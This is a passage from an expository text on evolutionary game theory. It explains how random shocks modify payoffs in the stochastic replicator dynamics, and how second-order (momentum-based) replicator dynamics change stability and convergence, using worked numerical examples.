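where W_i is a Brownian motion, independent for each strategy, and σ_i measures the size of the shocks.

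Hofbauer and Imhof (2009), in *Time Averages, Recurrence and Transience in the Stochastic Replicator Dynamics*, compared the long-run behaviour of this model with the folk theorem. They found that the relevant game is not the original one but a modified game with payoffs

F̃_i = F_i − σ_i²/2.

Volatility slows long-run growth. A group that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 50% the next ends up 25% smaller, although its average growth rate is zero. The modified payoffs subtract this loss.

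| Deterministic claim | Counterpart with random shocks |
|---|---|
| 1. Nash equilibria are rest points | Fails for mixed equilibria, since only corners are at rest |
| 2. Lyapunov stable rest points are Nash | If the population converges to a corner with positive probability, that corner is a Nash equilibrium of the modified game |
| 3. Limits of interior trajectories are Nash | If the population's average state over time converges, the limit is a Nash equilibrium of the modified game |
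| 4. Strict equilibria are asymptotically stable | Strict equilibria of the modified game attract nearby populations with a probability close to 1 |

In Hawk–Dove with σ_i² = 0.1 for both strategies, the population never settles, and in the long run the share of Hawks varies around one half with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the shocks to Hawks have a variance of 0.3 instead, the two modified payoffs are equal when 45% of the population plays Hawk, and this is the average share of Hawks over time.

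One of two reasons a strict equilibrium can fail to attract is that its strategy is too volatile for it to be an equilibrium of the modified game. In the coordination game with payoffs F = (x_1, 2x_2), the first corner is strict, since strategy 1 earns 1 there and strategy 2 earns 0. But if σ_1² = 3 and σ_2² = 0.5, the modified payoffs at that corner are −0.5 and −0.25, so strategy 2 does better there and the population has no chance of converging to it.

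Even a strict equilibrium of the modified game attracts nearby populations only with some probability. Let both variances in the coordination game be 1, which leaves the difference between payoffs unchanged. A direct calculation shows that a population with a share x on the first strategy ends up at the first corner with probability x², and otherwise at the second. Without shocks, every population with x above 2/3 would reach the first corner. With shocks, a population that starts at 90% has a 19% chance of ending up at the second corner, and one that starts at 99% has a 2% chance, because a series of unfavorable shocks to the first strategy can push its share below 2/3, where the second strategy earns more.

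The modification of payoffs also depends on the mathematical definition of the noise. The equation above uses Kiyosi Itô's definition of a random integral. Under Ruslan Stratonovich's definition, the correction cancels, and Hofbauer and Imhof show that every strict equilibrium of the original game attracts nearby starting states with probability close to 1.

### When payoffs determine acceleration

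In all the deterministic models so far, payoffs determine how fast the population moves. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* asks what happens if they determine its acceleration instead. In the second-order version of the replicator equation, the difference in payoffs sets the acceleration of the logarithm of the ratio of two shares:

d²/dt² ln(x_i/x_j) = F_i − F_j,

within each population. One way to obtain it is to let agents imitate others on the basis of accumulated payoffs instead of current ones.

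Claims 1 to 3 carry over to populations that start with zero velocity. Such a population stays at a Nash equilibrium if it starts there, and stable states and limits of interior trajectories are Nash equilibria. Claim 4 becomes the statement that strict equilibria, and only strict equilibria, attract all nearby populations that start at rest.

Convergence to a strict equilibrium is also eventually much faster under the second-order replicator equation than under the standard one. Suppose that one strategy always earns 1, the other always earns 0, and the population starts evenly divided. After 5 units of time, the worse strategy has a share of 0.7% under the standard equation and 0.0004% under the second-order one.

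The condition on velocity is necessary because momentum can carry a population away from a strict equilibrium. In the same example, suppose one agent in a million initially uses the worse strategy and its share is growing at a rate of 0.00001. Although this velocity is small, the ratio of the worse strategy's share to the better one's is growing at a proportional rate of 10. The worse strategy spreads for 10 units of time, until almost everyone uses it, before the better one takes over again. Growth and payoffs are negatively correlated throughout that period, so PC fails.

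Momentum can also eliminate strategies that survive under the replicator equation. In the entry game, entry died out while most monopolists would still have fought. In the second-order version, the logarithm of the ratio of yielding to fighting monopolists accelerates at the rate 2x, where x is the share of firms that enter. If the populations start at rest, entry raises the growth rate of this ratio, which never falls again. Fighting therefore disappears even after entry has almost stopped, and entry eventually becomes profitable again. But if 10% of firms enter and 10% of monopolists yield at the start, entrants first become rarer than one in a billion billion, so a real market would have none left by then.
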